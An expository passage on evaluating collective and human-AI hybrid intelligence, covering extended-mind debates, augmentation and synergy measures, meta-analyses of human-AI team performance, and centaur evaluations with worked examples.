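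A group's success depends most on having a way to check its answers. Suppose 10,000 agents try a problem independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. If a program can verify a solution, as it can with a formal proof, the group will almost certainly solve the problem. Otherwise, the group has to recognise the ten or so right answers among thousands of wrong ones, which may be harder than finding them. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent and the chance that any of them succeeds may be far lower.

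An examiner could separate these effects by running the same group at several sizes, with and without the checker. If the group improves only as fast as independent attempts would, it is just making more tries, while any faster improvement comes from cooperation. A flat organisation, where every agent is connected to every other, can't account for much of that cooperation at this scale, since 10,000 agents would need nearly 50 million connections. The software that decides which agents exchange messages is therefore a large part of what is being tested.

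## Measuring people and machines working together

A group can also include both people and machines. Many of the hybrids that examiners now see pair one person with one AI model. If a student passes an exam with a chatbot open in another window, the examiner has to decide whether to attribute the result to the student, the chatbot or the pair.

### Four kinds of hybrid

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use the word "hybrid" for several arrangements:

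- A person with ordinary aids, such as pen and paper or an internet connection.
- A machine-enhanced human, who uses a device that does part of the thinking, such as a translation program.
- A human-enhanced machine, where a program is in charge and calls on people for the parts it can't do, such as labelling an unclear photograph.
- A mixed team, in which people and machines each do a share of the work.

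The same person and software can move between these kinds within hours. A programmer who accepts or rejects the software's suggestions line by line is a machine-enhanced human. If the programmer has an AI agent write a whole component and then reviews the code, the two are closer to a team.

### Where the subject ends

Deciding what belongs to such a subject is partly a philosophical problem. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. They saw no reason to treat an object outside the head differently from a process inside it if both do the same job. They required the object to be always at hand, easy to use and reliable, and its owner to trust its contents automatically. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues more generally that people by nature build hybrid thinking systems. Critics reply that close interaction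 with an object doesn't make it part of anyone's mind. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) discusses this objection under the name "coupling/constitution fallacy".

The 1998 conditions for an extended mind, which include automatic trust in the tool, fit language models badly. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), such trust is the main way human-AI teams fail. By the 1998 standard, a user who accepts every answer has a more extended mind than one who checks.

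Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that works closely with the user and improves their thinking, so that the user loses at least that improvement when the element is absent. This definition does not depend on automatic trust. A drug does not count, because it acts inside the brain, and neither does a rule of thumb that the user has learned.

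The words "or more" allow for people losing skill. Suppose a person scores 60 before adopting a program and 72 with it, but only 55 without it after a year of use. Taking the program away then lowers the score by 17 points, although the program originally added 12. An examiner who first tested the person alone at the end of the year would overstate how much the program had helped.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish extension from other ways of using AI, with translation as an example. The table adds a row for a team.

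| Arrangement | In translation | Subject of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A program translates a novel and nobody intervenes | The program |
| Extension | A translator uses the program sentence by sentence and corrects its mistakes | The translator with the program |
| Team | The translator and the program each take half of the chapters | The two as a group |
| Internalisation | The translator has learned the program's best phrasings and no longer uses it | The translator alone |

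A program is an extender only if it lacks autonomy and the person stays in control. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a phone that shows the route while its owner decides where to go. By this criterion, an AI agent that works unsupervised for hours is a team member, not an extender.

An examiner can treat a calculator as part of the subject or as part of the environment, where pressing its keys is an action and its display is an observation. The person presses the same keys and earns the same reward either way, so the philosophical dispute matters less for scoring than one might expect. The choice does change how difficult the task is. If difficulty is the length of the shortest program that does a task acceptably well, multiplying two long numbers is easier in an environment that contains a calculator, because the program needs no method of multiplication. To compare people with and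 without calculators, the examiner should therefore give everyone the same environment and count the calculator as part of the subject.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether people should take college exams, job interviews and IQ tests with or without their extenders, and suggest that removing the extenders may be unethical. Where removing them is acceptable, an examiner can test people both ways and compare the results.

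### Three scores and two differences

The basic measurement needs three scores on the same kind of task: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. Two differences follow from them:

augmentation = score together − score of the person alone

synergy = score together − the better of the two scores alone

If a person scores 60, a machine 75 and the pair 72, augmentation is +12 and synergy is −3. The person did better with the machine's help, but the machine alone would have scored higher than the pair.

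Augmentation is the useful measure when a person must take part, for instance because the law requires a doctor to make the decision. Synergy is more useful to an employer who can use the person, the machine or both.

Measured synergy, the pair's score minus the better of the two solo scores, is slightly biased against the pair. Suppose the person, the machine and the pair would all score 70 in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The better solo score will then average about 71.7, because the examiner always picks the higher one, so synergy will average about −1.7 instead of 0. The bias shrinks when the person or the machine is clearly better than the other.

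### What the experiments found

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched more than 5,000 papers for experiments that reported all three scores. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On an IQ scale, a g of 1 would be 15 points.

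Average augmentation was +0.64, and average synergy was −0.23. AI helped people, but the pairs did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The averages hide large differences:

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not significant) |

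Two tasks from a single study show how much the person matters. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI that was 73% accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the AI 90%.

The review task also shows how a pair can score lower than its better member. Each review is either genuine or fake, so when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 48% of the time, and the AI is right in 69 of every 100 disagreements. A person who always accepts the AI's answer therefore scores 73%, the same as the AI. To do better, the person has to choose correctly in more than 69 of every 100 disagreements. A pair that scores 69% overall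 has chosen correctly in only about 60.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports a mathematical result that fits this hypothesis. A rule for combining a person's answer with the AI's generally can't produce synergy if it uses only their overall accuracy. The person also has to know something about the particular case.

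In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Average synergy in those three was +0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance. The data therefore mostly show that having a person decide after seeing the AI's output works badly.

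The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of 26 October 2026. This analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models, and uses 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Augmentation was +0.53 and synergy was −0.35. Almost all the studies are different from those in the earlier analysis, so the agreement between the two analyses is good evidence that the pattern is real. Synergy looks worse than before, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have changed.

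Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The other 91% can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done just as well without them.

Pairs showed more augmentation and more synergy when the partners divided the work. Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its answers, an effect that the 2024 analysis did not find. Vaccaro and colleagues report no gain in synergy from explanations, but they could easily have missed one because far fewer comparisons measured synergy. These comparisons don't prove cause, because studies in which the partners divided the work may differ in other ways too. AI agents read the papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

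Peer-reviewed experiments take time to publish, so most of the models they tested are weaker than today's strongest. If the pattern holds, augmentation should grow as AI improves, while synergy should become rarer wherever a person only approves or overrules the AI's answer.

### Separating two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use a version of item response theory, the method behind most adaptive tests, to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI. These estimates help show which people work well with AI, which a difference between averages can't do.

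In the simplest version of that theory, a person whose solo ability is 0 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. If the same person's ability with AI is 1.5, the chance rises to 62%. Someone else might have a higher solo ability and gain less from the AI.

Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to 667 people solving reasoning tasks. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People with low solo ability gained the most, but those with high solo ability still did best overall. Solo ability and the ability to work with AI were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with AI, but not alone. Northeastern Global News reports that some participants began with "Help me answer this question" without including the question.

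Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person working alone, so in the terms used here the gains are augmentation. This difference in terms can make the study seem to contradict the meta-analyses.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues more broadly that comparing people with and without AI can't show whether a gain comes from adding two contributions, from replacing the person's contribution, or from something that neither partner had. Suppose the question is whether two coins landed the same way up, and the person has seen one coin and the machine the other. Each is right half the time alone, and together they are always right. A person who copies the answers of a perfect machine also goes from 50% to 100%, but because the machine's answers replace their own. Testing the machine alone separates the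 two cases, since it scores 50% in the first and 100% in the second.

### Centaur evaluations

*Position: AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues that AI researchers should test people and AI together far more often. It calls such tests centaur evaluations, after the half-human, half-horse creature. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists what the designer of such a test has to specify: who the people are and what training they get, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how the examiner scores the result.

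The lab treats the result like the output of a factory, Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's computing budget and L is the person's time in minutes. The person alone is f(0, L) and the AI alone is f(K, 0). Consider an invented case in which a person scores 60 alone in 30 minutes:

| Minutes of the person's time | Score with the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75 |
| 5 | 79 |
| 30 | 72 |

In the first five minutes the person catches some of the AI's mistakes, but in the remaining 25 the person overrules correct answers. An examiner who tested only the 30-minute version would report a synergy of −3 and miss the +4 that five minutes would have produced. Few of the experiments described above varied the person's time in this way, so some of the average losses may come from giving people too much to do.

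Haupt argues that developers improve whatever they measure, so testing AI on human tasks leads them to build machines that replace people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, and expect far better results for society from testing people and AI together. These are predictions about how companies would respond to new tests. A company could raise its model's centaur score by making the model so capable that the person hardly matters. The test would favour cooperation only if it ranked models by how much better the person and the AI do together than the AI does alone, and together they often do worse.

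Centaur evaluations are still rare. They are expensive, slow and harder to repeat than automated tests, and many AI teams have little experience designing experiments with people. The lab lists its own evaluations as still in preparation. Simulated users could make such tests cheaper, but only if they behave like real ones. *ChatBench* (2025) describes a simulator that became noticeably better at predicting the joint accuracy of people and AI after training on real conversations.

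### Why a hybrid's score does not transfer

The same study, *ChatBench*, collected 7,336 conversations in which people answered 396 exam questions with the help of one of two language models. It found that a model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict its accuracy with a user, so a buyer can't work out from the model's published score how well a person and the model will perform together.

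A team's own score doesn't carry over to another team either. Suppose two people each work with two models:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72 | 86 |
| Ben | 78 | 80 |

Anna and Ben both average 79, but Ben is better with model X and Anna with model Y, so which of them is better at working with AI depends on the model. An examiner needs a grid like this one, with more people and more models, to find out how much the person, the model and the match between them each contribute to a score.

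Practice changes the score as well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn while working with AI. Someone who finds out after each case whether the AI was right can learn when to trust it. A short experiment without such feedback may therefore underestimate what an experienced pair can do.

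Replacing the model can then make that experience harmful. For example, a historian may have learned that a model often gets dates wrong and may always correct them from memory. If the next version gets nearly all dates right, the historian's corrections will introduce mistakes. Even if the new model is better in every respect, the pair may do worse until the historian adjusts. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that certification should cover what happens when an extender changes or stops working, as well as how it performs in use.

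In a later paper, *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo proposes judging individuals, human or machine, by what they contribute to the teams they are likely to join. This suits a world in which few people work without AI, but it makes every score depend on a set of partners, much as an IQ score depends on a norm group. Companies replace AI models much faster than human populations change, so these scores would go out of date sooner.

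### What a universal test of a hybrid would need

Very little of the research on universal tests has covered people and machines working together. In the anYnt trials, people and a Q-learning program worked through the environments separately, and Chmait's groups contained only programs. *The Measure of All Minds* has a chapter on evaluating collective and hybrid systems, but the experiments on people working with AI come from other researchers, who use tasks such as spotting fake reviews. Those tasks suit literate adults, and their difficulty depends on who does them.

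Still, environments with a calculated difficulty would help with these experiments, because a person who has done a task alone can't do it again with a machine as if it were new. An examiner who can generate new environments of the same complexity could test the person alone, the machine alone and the pair without using the same environment twice.

The adaptive test of 2010 would need changes to measure a person and a machine together, because they work at different speeds. The machine would play the first 35 rounds alone, since the time slots in those rounds are too short for a person. The version that counts interactions instead of seconds avoids this problem if the machine waits for the person.

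The search for a good interface also grows, because the examiner has to find a suitable format for the person, another for the machine, and a way for the two to exchange information. With 1,000 possibilities for each, there would be a billion combinations. The result depends on the combination chosen, just as a model's result depends on the software around it, so the examiner would have to publish that combination along with the model's version and the person's training.

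The score should also cover tasks that neither partner can do alone, which the meta-analyses leave out. Demand levels, like those Zhou and colleagues use for written questions, could help identify these tasks. Suppose a person has level 2 in knowledge and level 4 in reasoning, and a model has level 5 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning. Each should fail alone at a task that needs level 4 knowledge and level 3 reasoning, but together they might succeed. If the pair does no better than the stronger partner on such tasks, they are failing to combine their abilities.

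A much simpler first experiment could reuse the small networks of cells from the anYnt trials and show each participant which move Q-learning would make. People and the program scored almost the same in those trials, so neither partner would dominate. Because people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the researchers would need about 140 people working alone and another 140 working with the program to have an 80% chance of detecting an augmentation of 0.05, compared with 20 people in the original trial.
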